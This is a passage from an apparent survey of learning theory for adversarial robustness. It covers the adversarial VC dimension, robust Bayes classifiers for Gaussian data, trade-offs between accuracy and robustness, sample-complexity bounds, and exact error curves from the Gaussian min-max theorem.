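For halfspaces, Cullina and colleagues proved that $v=d+1$ for any $\ell_p$ attack with $p\ge1$, at any radius, the same as without an attack. To see why it cannot be larger, take $d+2$ labelled examples. Their margins $m_i=y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)$ are linear in the $d+1$ numbers that make up $w$ and $b$, so there are coefficients $a_i$, not all zero, with $\sum_ia_im_i=0$ for every halfspace. Choose the sign of the coefficients so that $\sum_ia_i\ge0$. Suppose some halfspace resists the attack on exactly the examples with $a_i>0$. Then $m_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ is positive for those examples and not positive for the rest, so $\sum_ia_i(m_i-\varepsilon\|w\|_*)$ is positive. But this sum equals $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\sum_ia_i$, which is at most zero, so no halfspace can produce this pattern. The argument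 works because the attack subtracts the same amount from every margin.

In the worst case over distributions, the VC guarantee for halfspaces requires on the order of $d$ examples for a fixed accuracy, with or without an adversary. Yin and colleagues object that this does not explain why robust generalisation seems harder in practice. The guarantee is consistent with the Gaussian example of Schmidt and colleagues, in which robustness multiplies the data required by about $\sqrt d$. A distribution that is far easier than the worst case can become harder under attack and still need no more than order $d$ examples. When $n=d=10{,}000$, as in the numerical example, the VC bound is vacuous, but the norm-based bound still limits the gap.

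### Predictors from outside the class

Halfspaces are a favourable case. Cullina and colleagues constructed other classes whose adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily larger or smaller than the ordinary one. When it is larger, robust learning can be harder than ordinary learning. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that for some classes of finite VC dimension and some adversaries, no amount of data lets a proper learner learn robustly. A proper learner must return a predictor from the class, as adversarial training does. They also proved that an improper learner, which may return any predictor, can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension against every adversary.

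A small example shows how proper learning can fail. There are $3k$ possible inputs, all with label $+1$. For every set $T$ of $k$ inputs, the class has one predictor $h_T$, which outputs $+1$ everywhere except at a single point $z_T$. The adversary can move an input to $z_T$ if the input belongs to $T$. This class has VC dimension 1, because no predictor outputs $-1$ at two points. But $h_T$ fails under attack on exactly the inputs in $T$. Suppose that the data come uniformly from the $2k$ inputs outside some unknown set $T^*$, and the learner sees $k$ examples. The predictor $h_{T^*}$ has no robust error, but the learner cannot tell which unseen inputs belong to $T^*$. On average, at least half of the inputs in any set $T$ it picks lie outside $T^*$, so its expected robust error is at least 25%. The same construction with a larger $k$ gives this bound for a larger sample. The constant predictor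 $+1$ also has no robust error, but a proper learner cannot choose it because it is outside the class.

The improper learner of Montasser and colleagues was complicated, and its guarantee could require a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, replaced it with a much simpler one. Bagging is an old technique that trains a model on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. In this version, each run draws a number $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$, samples $t$ times with replacement from the first $t$ examples, and finds a predictor in the class with the lowest robust error on that sample. If some predictor in the class has zero robust error, the vote has, with probability $1-\eta$, a robust error of order

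$$\frac{v_0+\log(1/\eta)}{n},$$

where $v_0$ is the ordinary VC dimension. Without that assumption, a version that combines bagging with boosting has an excess robust error of order $\sqrt{v_0/n}$, up to logarithmic factors.

Voting helps because the adversary must find one perturbation that fools at least half of the predictors, instead of exploiting the weak point of a single predictor. In the example above, $z_T$ fools only $h_T$, so the vote is wrong only if at least half of the runs return the same predictor.

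The number of runs is of the order of the dual VC dimension plus $\log(1/\eta)$. The dual VC dimension is the VC dimension with the roles of predictors and inputs swapped, so it is the largest number of predictors on which the inputs produce every pattern of outputs. For some classes it is exponential in $v_0$. Montasser proved that a learner that can only run a robust training routine cannot always succeed with fewer runs, even with unlimited data.

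For halfspaces, the dual VC dimension is of the same order as the VC dimension, so bagging takes on the order of $d$ runs and achieves a robust error of order $d/n$ when some halfspace has zero robust error. The adversarial VC dimension is $d+1$, so classical theory gives a single run of ordinary robust training a rate of $(d/n)\log(n/d)$. Bagging improves on this by at most a logarithmic factor, and its majority vote of halfspaces is usually not a linear classifier. The failure of proper learning is therefore a concern for general classes, but not for linear models under norm-bounded attacks.

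### Central limit theorems

All of these results bound an error from above. A confidence interval requires a central limit theorem, which describes how the error fluctuates from sample to sample. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, proved two such theorems for the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can reach, not just linear or other parametric ones. When this optimal risk is computed from $n$ examples, its fluctuations are of order $1/\sqrt n$ and asymptotically Gaussian. The first theorem centres them on the expected value of the sample quantity, which may differ from the true risk. The second centres them on a population risk, but only after the data are smoothed with noise.

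Both theorems assume a penalty on the adversary that rises smoothly with distance, such as $(\text{distance}/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$, so neither covers the usual perturbation ball. Kim and Kwon give an example in which, under a hard limit on distance, a tiny change in the data makes the lowest robust error jump. Three equally likely classes sit at the points $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the adversary can make $\ell_1$ attacks of radius 1. It can move all three points to the origin, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 2/3. If the third point moves outward by any amount, the adversary can no longer make it coincide with either of the others, and the lowest robust error drops to 1/3.

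They also bound the excess risk of the classifier that does best on the sample. For $d\ge3$ the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, or faster if the data lie in a set of lower dimension. With ten input dimensions, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as much data, while halving the bounds for linear classifiers takes four times as much. The rate is slow because the excess risk is measured against every possible classifier.

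These theorems do not directly add anything for linear models, since the best classifier overall may not be linear. Testing a linear classifier does not require them either. If the weights $w$ are fixed before the test examples are drawn, the closed form makes the robust loss an ordinary function of each example, and the classical central limit theorem applies even with a hard perturbation ball. For example, with 10,000 test examples and a measured robust error of 40%, the 95% confidence interval extends about one percentage point on either side.

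## Gaussian classification: the best robust classifier and the data it needs

For two Gaussian classes, we can calculate the lowest possible robust error, which complexity bounds don't give because they hold for every data distribution. We assume the labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally likely, and an input with label $y$ is Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. We write $b$ for the radius of an $\ell_2$ attack and keep $\varepsilon$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

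### The robust error of a linear rule

For a linear rule with weights $w$, the product $y(w\cdot x)$ on a new example is Gaussian with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. The attack subtracts $b\|w\|_2$ from it, and the rule fails if the result is zero or less. Its robust error rate is therefore

$$R_b(w)=\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-b\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. For attacks in other norms, the dual norm replaces $\|w\|_2$.

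Doubling $w$ leaves the fraction unchanged, so only the direction of $w$ matters, and the best direction makes the fraction as large as possible. Setting its derivative to zero shows that $\mu-bw/\|w\|_2$ must be a multiple of $\Sigma w$. Since the length of $w$ is free, we can choose it so that the multiple is 1. With $\tau=b/\|w\|_2$, the condition becomes $\mu=(\Sigma+\tau I)w$, and the best weights are

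$$w_b=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{with }\tau\text{ fixed by}\quad \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2=b.$$

The left side of the second equation rises from zero towards $\|\mu\|_2$ as $\tau$ grows, so each radius below $\|\mu\|_2$ corresponds to exactly one $\tau$. When $b \ge \|\mu\|_2$, the adversary can centre both clouds at the origin, and every classifier then has a robust error of at least 50%.

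Without an attack, $\tau=0$ and $w_0=\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ is the classical linear discriminant. The robust weights are those the classical formula would give if every input entry had additional noise of variance $\tau$. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) states the solution in this form. The result comes from *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019), and *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives a simplified statement of it. The two earlier papers cover attacks in any norm.

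### Why no other classifier does better

The rule $w_b$ is the best linear classifier, and Bhagoji and colleagues proved that no nonlinear classifier has a lower robust error either. It is therefore the robust Bayes classifier.

The proof uses an adversary who ignores the classifier and shifts every positive input by $-z$ and every negative input by $+z$, where $z=\tau w_b$. This vector has length $b$, so the shift is allowed. The shifted classes are Gaussian with means $\pm(\mu-z)$, and $\mu-z=\Sigma w_b$. Their classical discriminant is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)=w_b$, with an error of $\bar\Phi\big(\sqrt{w_b^\top\Sigma w_b}\big)$. No classifier has a lower error against this shift, so none has a lower robust error, because the adversary can always choose this shift. The classifier $w_b$ has exactly this robust error, because $w_b\cdot\mu-b\|w_b\|_2=w_b^\top\Sigma w_b$.

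A similar argument works for any two equally likely classes. If two inputs from opposite classes lie within $2b$ of each other, the adversary can make them coincide, so a classifier gets at most one of them right. Pairing off as much of the two classes as possible in this way gives a lower bound on the robust error. Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, and Bhagoji and colleagues proved that the resulting bound equals the lowest robust error any classifier can reach.

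They computed the bound for 2,000 images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, adversarially trained networks did worse than the bound, especially on CIFAR-10 and at larger radii. But the calculation covers only the sampled images, and the true minimum for the population may be higher. High-dimensional samples are sparse, so two classes may overlap under attack even if few sampled images are close together.

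### A precise feature and a durable one

Let $\mu=(0.2,\,1)$ and $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,1)$. The first feature has a small mean but very little noise, and used alone it would misclassify 2.3% of unaltered inputs. The second has a larger mean but much more noise, and used alone would misclassify 15.9%. Choosing $\tau=1$ gives $w_b=(0.2/1.01,\ 1/2)\approx(0.198,\,0.5)$. This vector has length 0.538, so it is the best rule for an attack of radius $b\approx0.538$.

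| Rule | Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | (20, 1) | 1.3% | 99.5% |
| Best under attack | (0.198, 0.5) | 14.0% | 30.8% |

The standard rule gives the first feature twenty times the weight of the second because the first is so precise. But the attack can move that feature by more than five of its standard deviations, far past zero. Against the robust rule, the worst perturbation moves the positive class mean from $(0.2,\,1)$ to about $(0.002,\,0.5)$. Because this leaves the first feature with a mean near zero, the robust rule relies mostly on the second, and its standard error is close to the 15.9% that the second feature would give alone.

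More data can't remove this trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since both rules already use the exact $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. It arises because the attack can move every feature equally far, whereas the features naturally vary by different amounts. The two rules agree at every radius if $\mu$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, as it always is when $\Sigma=\sigma^2I$. The best direction is then always $\mu$, and the lowest robust error is $\bar\Phi\big((\|\mu\|_2-b)/\sigma\big)$. An attack still raises the error, but the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. Bhagoji and colleagues note that the same is true for any $\Sigma$ if the perturbation set has the same shape as the Gaussian cloud.

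The best rule also depends on the norm of the attack. With $\Sigma=I$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attack, it shrinks every entry of $\mu$ towards zero by $\varepsilon$ and drops the entries smaller than $\varepsilon$. This changes the direction of $\mu$ unless all its non-zero entries have the same size. Dan and colleagues compare two problems that are equally easy without an attack, using $\varepsilon=6/\sqrt d$. If $\mu$ has all $d$ entries equal to $6/\sqrt d$, the attack can erase every feature, and the lowest robust error is 50%. If $\mu=(6,0,\dots,0)$, the lowest robust error falls to about one in a billion as $d$ grows.

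### Many weak features against one strong one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a more extreme trade-off in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The first feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95, and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other $d$ features are Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d=0.03$, each of these barely predicts the label by itself, but the sign of their average is right more than 99% of the time.

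An $\ell_\infty$ adversary with $\varepsilon=2\eta=0.06$ can change the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that all of them now point to the wrong class. The classifier that averages them drops from over 99% accuracy to under 1%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for every classifier, linear or not, a standard accuracy of at least $1-\eta'$ implies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\eta'.$$

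When the first feature of an example is right, the adversary can give the other features the distribution of the wrong class. The result looks just like an unaltered example of that class whose first feature is wrong. A classifier must go by the first feature to get the altered example right, so it misclassifies the unaltered one. For $p=0.95$, the first feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so each percentage point of standard error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% under attack. Using the first feature alone gives 95% for both, as long as $\varepsilon<1$.

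Tsipras and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can produce a classifier that is accurate but not robust. With $\eta\ge4/\sqrt d$ and $p\le0.975$, a linear support vector machine with unit-length weights that minimises the expected loss is over 99% accurate on unaltered inputs and under 1% accurate under attack. Minimising the expected adversarial loss instead gives accuracy $p$ in both cases.

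The theorem assumes a distribution on which no classifier is both accurate and robust. Natural images may not have such a distribution, since people seem to classify them well despite small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. In their experiments on MNIST, adversarial training improved standard accuracy when training images were scarce but reduced it when they were plentiful. This is consistent with a trade-off caused by the data distribution rather than by a shortage of training images, although the training method could also be the cause.

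### Unequal classes

Even with $\Sigma=I$ and an $\ell_2$ attack, a trade-off appears when one class is more common. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out the best classifier when the positive class has probability $\pi$. For $b<\|\mu\|_2$, it predicts $+1$ if

$$x\cdot\mu\ >\ \frac{q}{2\,(1-b/\|\mu\|_2)},\qquad q=\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

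The direction is still $\mu$, but the threshold moves away from zero as $b$ grows. The attack reduces the effective distance between each class centre and the origin from $\|\mu\|_2$ to $\|\mu\|_2-b$. The input then carries less information about the label, so the best classifier relies more on how common each class is.

Dobriban and colleagues plot a case with $\|\mu\|_2=1$, $\pi=0.2$ and $b=0.5$. The best threshold is 0.69 without an attack and 1.39 with one. The lower threshold has a standard error of 11.2% and a robust error of 20.8%, which is worse than always predicting the common class. The higher threshold raises the standard error to 13.7% and lowers the robust error to 18.6%. But the gain in robustness comes entirely from the common class. Under attack, the higher threshold misclassifies 81% of the rare class, compared with 58% for the lower one.

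Dobriban and colleagues also showed that more complex classifiers can't avoid this trade-off, because for every classifier there is a linear one with direction $\mu$ that does at least as well on both errors. Their proof uses Gaussian isoperimetry. Among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded by $b$ in every direction. The region where a classifier errs under attack is the region where it errs without one, expanded by $b$, so half-spaces are the best error regions. Moving the linear rule's threshold therefore gives every best possible combination of standard and robust error.

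With three classes, the best robust classifier can change abruptly. If the classes are centred at $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$ on a line, with proportions of 35%, 30% and 35%, the best classifier under attack can be one that never predicts the middle class.

### One example or about √d

All these results assume $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are known. To study how much data it takes to learn a robust rule, Schmidt and colleagues chose a setting in which a very good robust classifier exists. The mean has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry has size 1, and $\Sigma=\sigma^2I$ with $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. The adversary makes $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of radius at most 1/4. Anyone who knows $\mu$ can use the rule $\mathrm{sign}(\mu\cdot x)$, whose robust error goes to zero as $d$ grows.

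A single training example is enough for standard accuracy. The vector $\hat w=y_1x_1$ is $\mu$ plus noise of size $\sigma$ in every entry. Then $\hat w\cdot\mu$ is about $d$ and $\|\hat w\|_2$ is about $\sigma\sqrt d$, so the fraction in the formula for the error is about $\sqrt d/\sigma^2=1/c^2$, which does not depend on the dimension. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the standard error is at most 1% with high probability if $c$ is small enough.

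Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the rule must also overcome the penalty $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_1$, and noise in the weights makes this penalty large. If $\hat w$ is the average of $y_ix_i$ over $n$ examples, the noise in each weight has size $\sigma/\sqrt n$. As long as the noise dominates, $\|\hat w\|_1$ is about $0.8\,d\sigma/\sqrt n$. The average robust margin is then about $d-0.8\,\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$, which is positive only if $n$ exceeds $0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, a number of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. The theorem confirms this estimate. For $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac14d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, the averaging rule has a robust error of at most 1% with high probability when

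$$n\ \ge\ C\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d,$$

and for smaller radii one example is still enough.

The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm. Draw $\mu$ from a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions and keep $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$. If

$$n\ \le\ C'\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$, hardly better than guessing. The constants $C$ and $C'$ do not depend on $d$.

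The proof uses the distribution of $\mu$ given the $n$ training examples, which is Gaussian. Its mean $m$ is the average of $y_ix_i$ multiplied by $n/(n+\sigma^2)$. Over random draws of $\mu$ and the data, every entry of $m$ has variance $n/(n+\sigma^2)$, so when $n$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, the largest entry is about $\sqrt{2n(\log d)/\sigma^2}$. If this is below $\varepsilon$, the adversary can shift new positive examples by $-m$ and new negative ones by $+m$. Given only the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, and any classifier is right half the time. The shift is the same for all classifiers, which may help explain why adversarial examples made for one model often fool another.

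The required sample size thus grows like $\sqrt d$, up to a logarithmic factor. Some later papers give the lower bound as order $d$, including Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, and Hayes (2020), *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*. Bhagoji and colleagues also write the bound with a factor of $d$, but it agrees with the $\sqrt d$ bound because they rescale the noise to 1, which makes their $\varepsilon$ smaller. They also computed the exact minimum error for this problem at every $n$, and report that this result closes the logarithmic gap.

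The separation appears slowly as $d$ grows because the constants are small. For example, when $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=5$, $\varepsilon=0.25$ and every entry of the mean is 1 or −1, the averaging rule with one example has a standard error of about 0.004% and a robust error of around one half. With four examples, the robust error falls to about 0.03%. The number of examples needed for low robust error reaches around 100 only when the dimension is as large as $d=10^8$, with $\sigma=50$ and the same $\varepsilon$.

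Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks. On Street View House Numbers, a dataset with over 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than accuracy under attack. The extra data for robust learning may not need labels. Dan and colleagues cite several papers from 2019 that used unlabelled inputs for this purpose.

### The rate for larger samples

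For $\Sigma=\sigma^2I$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the averaging rule approaches $\mathrm{sign}(\mu\cdot x)$ as data accumulate, which is usually not the robust Bayes classifier. Dan and colleagues simulate this case with 50 features, $\Sigma=I$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, where only the first feature has a mean above $\varepsilon$. When that mean is 1.1 and the others are 0.1, the averaging rule's robust error tends to 19.9%, while the lowest possible is 15.9%.

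Their own estimator replaces $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by the sample mean of $y_ix_i$ and its sample covariance, finds the adversary's best shift $\hat z$ for these estimates, and returns $\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\mu-\hat z)$. They describe the difficulty of a problem by its adversarial signal-to-noise ratio,

$$r=2\sqrt{(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)},$$

the distance between the class centres after the adversary's best shift, measured in units of the noise. The lowest possible robust error is $\bar\Phi(r/2)$. For any $r$ above a fixed positive constant, the excess robust error of their estimator is at most of order

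$$r\,e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac dn,$$

and no estimator can guarantee better than order $e^{-(1/8+o(1))r^2}\,d/n$ over all problems with the same $r$. The $o(1)$ term vanishes as $r$ grows. The two bounds agree in $d$ and $n$ and almost agree in $r$.

The lower bound again uses the adversary's fixed shift. After the shift, the learner faces an ordinary classification problem with signal-to-noise ratio $r$, so robust learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning at that ratio. The excess robust error falls like $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ of typical complexity bounds. For $\ell_2$ attacks, this is because the robust error is flat near its minimum, so an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the direction of the weights raises it only by order $d/n$.

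An attack therefore slows learning by lowering $r$. In the two-feature example, $r$ falls from 4.47 to 1.00 and $e^{-r^2/8}$ rises from 0.08 to 0.88, so the excess error at a given sample size is roughly ten times as large. With $\Sigma=I$ and an $\ell_2$ attack, the ratio of robust to ordinary excess error is about $e^{b\|\mu\|_2-b^2/2}$. This ratio stays bounded if $b$ is at most of order $1/\|\mu\|_2$, but Dan and colleagues show that it can be exponential in $d$ for large means and radii, mostly because the ordinary excess error is tiny when the classes are far apart.

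Dan and colleagues present their result as a generalisation of Schmidt and colleagues' result, but the two are informative at different sample sizes. Dan and colleagues' estimator inverts the sample covariance matrix, so it needs more than $d$ examples, whereas Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound concerns sample sizes of around $\sqrt d$.

An attack does not change the VC dimension of halfspaces, but that dimension reflects the hardest distributions, and the Gaussian problem of Schmidt and colleagues is much easier. Its classes are so far apart that even weights nearly perpendicular to $\mu$ classify well, and one example is enough to find such weights. Under attack, these weights are no longer good enough, and the learner needs about $\sqrt d$ examples, which is still fewer than $d$. In the bounds of Dan and colleagues, an attack changes the factor that depends on the distribution but not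 the factor $d/n$.

### Whether more data can do harm

Two papers from 2020 reported that additional data can make adversarially trained models worse on unaltered inputs. In *More data can expand the generalization gap between adversarially robust and standard models*, Chen, Min, Zhang and Karbasi compared the test loss of adversarial and ordinary training. According to Hayes's summary, they proved that, depending on $\varepsilon$, the difference can either keep growing as data are added or grow and then shrink. Min and colleagues then studied the test loss of the adversarially trained model alone.

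Both used the linear loss $-y(w\cdot x)$, which rewards a correct score in proportion to its size and never levels off. To keep the weights finite, Min and colleagues require $|w_j|\le W$. Let $\bar u_j$ be the average of $y_ix_{ij}$ over the training set. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, training maximises $w_j\bar u_j-\varepsilon|w_j|$ separately for every feature, so

$$\hat w_j=\begin{cases}W\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar u_j)&\text{if }|\bar u_j|>\varepsilon\\ 0&\text{if }|\bar u_j|<\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

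If $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\mu_j$, a small sample may still produce a $\bar u_j$ above $\varepsilon$ by chance, but a large one almost never does. As the sample grows, the weight is therefore more likely to be zero, and the expected test loss rises. With one feature, $\mu=1$, $\sigma=2$, $W=1$ and $\varepsilon=1.5$, the expected loss on unaltered inputs is −0.30 for 4 examples, −0.16 for 16 and −0.02 for 64. The loss rises because training more often returns no classifier, not because the model makes more mistakes. At $n=4$, a non-zero weight already has the right sign 98% of the time, and this share increases with $n$.

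Min and colleagues also state that when $\varepsilon$ is slightly below the class means, the loss falls, rises and falls again as $n$ grows, a pattern known as double descent. The formula for $\hat w_j$ contradicts this. If $\varepsilon<\mu_j$, the probability that $\bar u_j>\varepsilon$ increases with $n$ and the probability that $\bar u_j<-\varepsilon$ decreases, so the expected loss falls with every additional example. Double descent appears if features with $|\bar u_j|<\varepsilon$ get the weight $-W\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar u_j)$, but a weight of zero gives a lower training loss.

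They also have evidence that does not rely on the linear loss. In a two-dimensional problem with step-shaped boundaries, they prove that more data always increases the actual error rate when perturbations are large. They report similar behaviour in experiments with support vector machines and linear regression.

Hayes objected that the Gaussian model with a linear classifier is a poor guide to adversarial training, because the classifier can remain accurate on unaltered inputs even when $\varepsilon$ is enormous. He studied gradient descent without a limit on the weights. On average, a step of size $\alpha$ changes a negative weight by $\alpha(\mu_j+\varepsilon)$ and a positive one by $\alpha(\mu_j-\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon>\mu_j$, the weight moves back and forth across zero. The upward steps are longer than the downward ones, so the weight spends more time above zero, where its sign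 is correct. With $\varepsilon=1.5\mu_j$, it is positive in five steps out of six.

A large $\varepsilon$ can still be harmful. The weight's upward and downward movements balance in the long run only if it is positive for a fraction $\tfrac12(1+\mu_j/\varepsilon)$ of the time, which is only 52.5% at $\varepsilon=20\mu_j$. Hayes reports 84.06% accuracy in one dimension at that radius, close to the best possible 84.13%, but accuracy would have been about 16% if training had stopped while the weight was negative. With 100 features, accuracy reached 100% for radii up to four times the class mean. At ten times the mean, it averaged between 80% and 90% with the linear loss and swung between 0% and 100% with the hinge loss.

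The hinge and cross-entropy losses behaved much like the linear loss in most of these runs because zero weights minimise the average robust loss for any convex, decreasing margin loss $g$ when no $|\bar u_j|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. By Jensen's inequality, the average robust loss is at least $g(w\cdot\bar u-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)$, which under this condition is at least $g(0)$, the loss at zero weights. The sign of a trained weight then depends on where gradient descent stops. The linear loss causes the all-or-nothing weights at smaller radii, and a test loss that can rise while the predictions remain correct. But the collapse comes from training at a radius above all the class means, where every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%.

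Hayes did not find such lasting accuracy in a residual network on CIFAR-10. When trained with $\varepsilon=127/255$ or more, the network never exceeded the 10% accuracy of random guessing. In the one-dimensional Gaussian problem, by contrast, the accuracy of a classifier without an intercept depends only on the sign of its weight.

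## Exact error curves when dimension grows with the sample

Rates such as $d/n$ leave out constants, so they don't give the error of a model trained on, say, twice as many examples as it has weights. In the proportional regime, where $n$ and $d$ grow with $n/d$ fixed, theorists can calculate that error exactly, with and without an attack.

### The trade-off that unlimited data leaves in regression

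Let $y=w_0\cdot x+\xi$, where the entries of $x$ are independent standard Gaussians and the noise $\xi$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. With the noise in the targets counted as error, a model with weights $w$ has standard error $v^2=\sigma^2+\|w-w_0\|_2^2$. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the formula of Xing and colleagues for the robust error then becomes

$$R_\varepsilon(w)=v^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\varepsilon\|w\|_2\,v+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

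As in the noiseless case, the best weights have the form $w=a\,w_0$. With $\|w_0\|_2=1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the errors are as follows.

| Multiple $a$ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The robust error is lowest at $a\approx0.73$. Between 0.73 and 1, shortening the weights lowers the robust error but raises the standard error. Below 0.73, shortening them raises both, so $a=0.5$ is worse than $a\approx0.73$ on both errors. Javanmard and colleagues derive the curve of best combinations of standard and robust error for any radius and noise level. No linear model can beat this curve, however much training data it uses.

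There was no such trade-off for two equally common Gaussian classes with $\Sigma=I$ and an $\ell_2$ attack, because only the direction of $w$ matters in that case. In regression the length of $w$ also matters, because accurate prediction requires weights as long as $w_0$, but longer weights increase the damage from an attack.

### Replacing a random matrix with two random vectors

The trained weights $\hat w$ depend on the whole random matrix $X$ of inputs, usually through an equation with no explicit solution. But the formula for $R_\varepsilon$ uses only the length of $\hat w$ and its distance from $w_0$. In the proportional regime, these two numbers converge to constants. Researchers usually find the constants with the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which extends an inequality that Yehoram Gordon published in 1988.

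The theorem applies to problems of the form

$$\min_z\ \max_u\ \big[\,u^\top Xz+\psi(z,u)\,\big],$$

where $X$ has independent standard Gaussian entries, $\psi$ is convex in $z$ and concave in $u$, and $z$ and $u$ range over convex, compact sets. It compares this problem with an auxiliary one,

$$\min_z\ \max_u\ \big[\,\|z\|_2\,g\cdot u+\|u\|_2\,h\cdot z+\psi(z,u)\,\big],$$

where $g$ and $h$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors with $n$ and $d$ entries. If the optimal value of the auxiliary problem converges to a constant, the optimal value of the original converges to the same constant. With some extra work, the same holds for quantities such as the length of the minimising $z$. Gordon's inequality relates the two values in one direction without requiring convexity, and convexity supplies the other direction. The vector $u$ is a device of the proof and has nothing to do with the adversary.

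Ordinary least squares makes a good first example. Write $z=w-w_0$ and let $\xi$ be the vector of noise in the targets. Training minimises $\|Xz-\xi\|_2$, and since the length of a vector is its largest product with a vector $u$ of length at most 1, this is

$$\min_z\ \max_{\|u\|_2\le1}\ \big[\,u^\top Xz-u\cdot\xi\,\big].$$

In the auxiliary problem, suppose $z$ has length $\alpha$. The best $u$ points along $\alpha g-\xi$, a vector of $n$ independent Gaussians with variance $\alpha^2+\sigma^2$, and contributes about $\sqrt n\sqrt{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}$. The best direction for $z$ is opposite to $h$, which contributes about $-\alpha\sqrt d$. All that remains is to minimise

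$$\sqrt n\,\sqrt{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}-\sqrt d\,\alpha$$

over the single number $\alpha$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha^2=\sigma^2d/(n-d)$ for $n>d$, the classical answer. If $n<d$, the expression reaches zero at a finite $\alpha$, which means that the model can fit every target exactly.

Javanmard and colleagues use the same approach for adversarial training. They replace the inner maximum with its closed form and introduce the residuals as separate variables, tied to $w$ by a constraint, so that the objective becomes linear in $X$. The auxiliary problem then reduces to a minimax problem over five numbers, one of which is the distance $\|\hat w-w_0\|_2$. This problem is convex in the two numbers to be minimised and concave in the three to be maximised, so a computer can solve it quickly. The solution also gives the length of $\hat w$, and the formula for $R_\varepsilon$ then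 gives both errors.

### Regression at a fixed ratio of examples to inputs

Without adversarial training, the limits have simple formulas. For $n>d$, the squared length of $\hat w$ is $\|w_0\|_2^2+\alpha^2$. For $n<d$, let $\hat w$ be the interpolator with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, and let $\rho=n/d$. Only a share $\rho$ of the squared length of $w_0$ lies in the span of the data, so with $\|w_0\|_2=1$ the interpolator's squared distance from $w_0$ is $1-\rho+\sigma^2\rho/(1-\rho)$, and its squared length is $\rho+\sigma^2\rho/(1-\rho)$. The errors below are for $\sigma=0.5$ and an attack of radius 0.5 on the trained model.

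| $n/d$ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 0.8 | 1.45 | 3.19 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.01 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1.04 |
| unlimited | 0.25 | 0.90 |

Both errors diverge at $n=d$, where the model can only just fit every noisy target and needs weights with a very large norm to do so. When data is scarce, noise makes $\hat w$ less accurate and increases its norm, and both effects increase the robust error. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.25 with or without an attack. At $n/d=2$, least squares has a far lower error than this on unaltered inputs but a higher one under attack.

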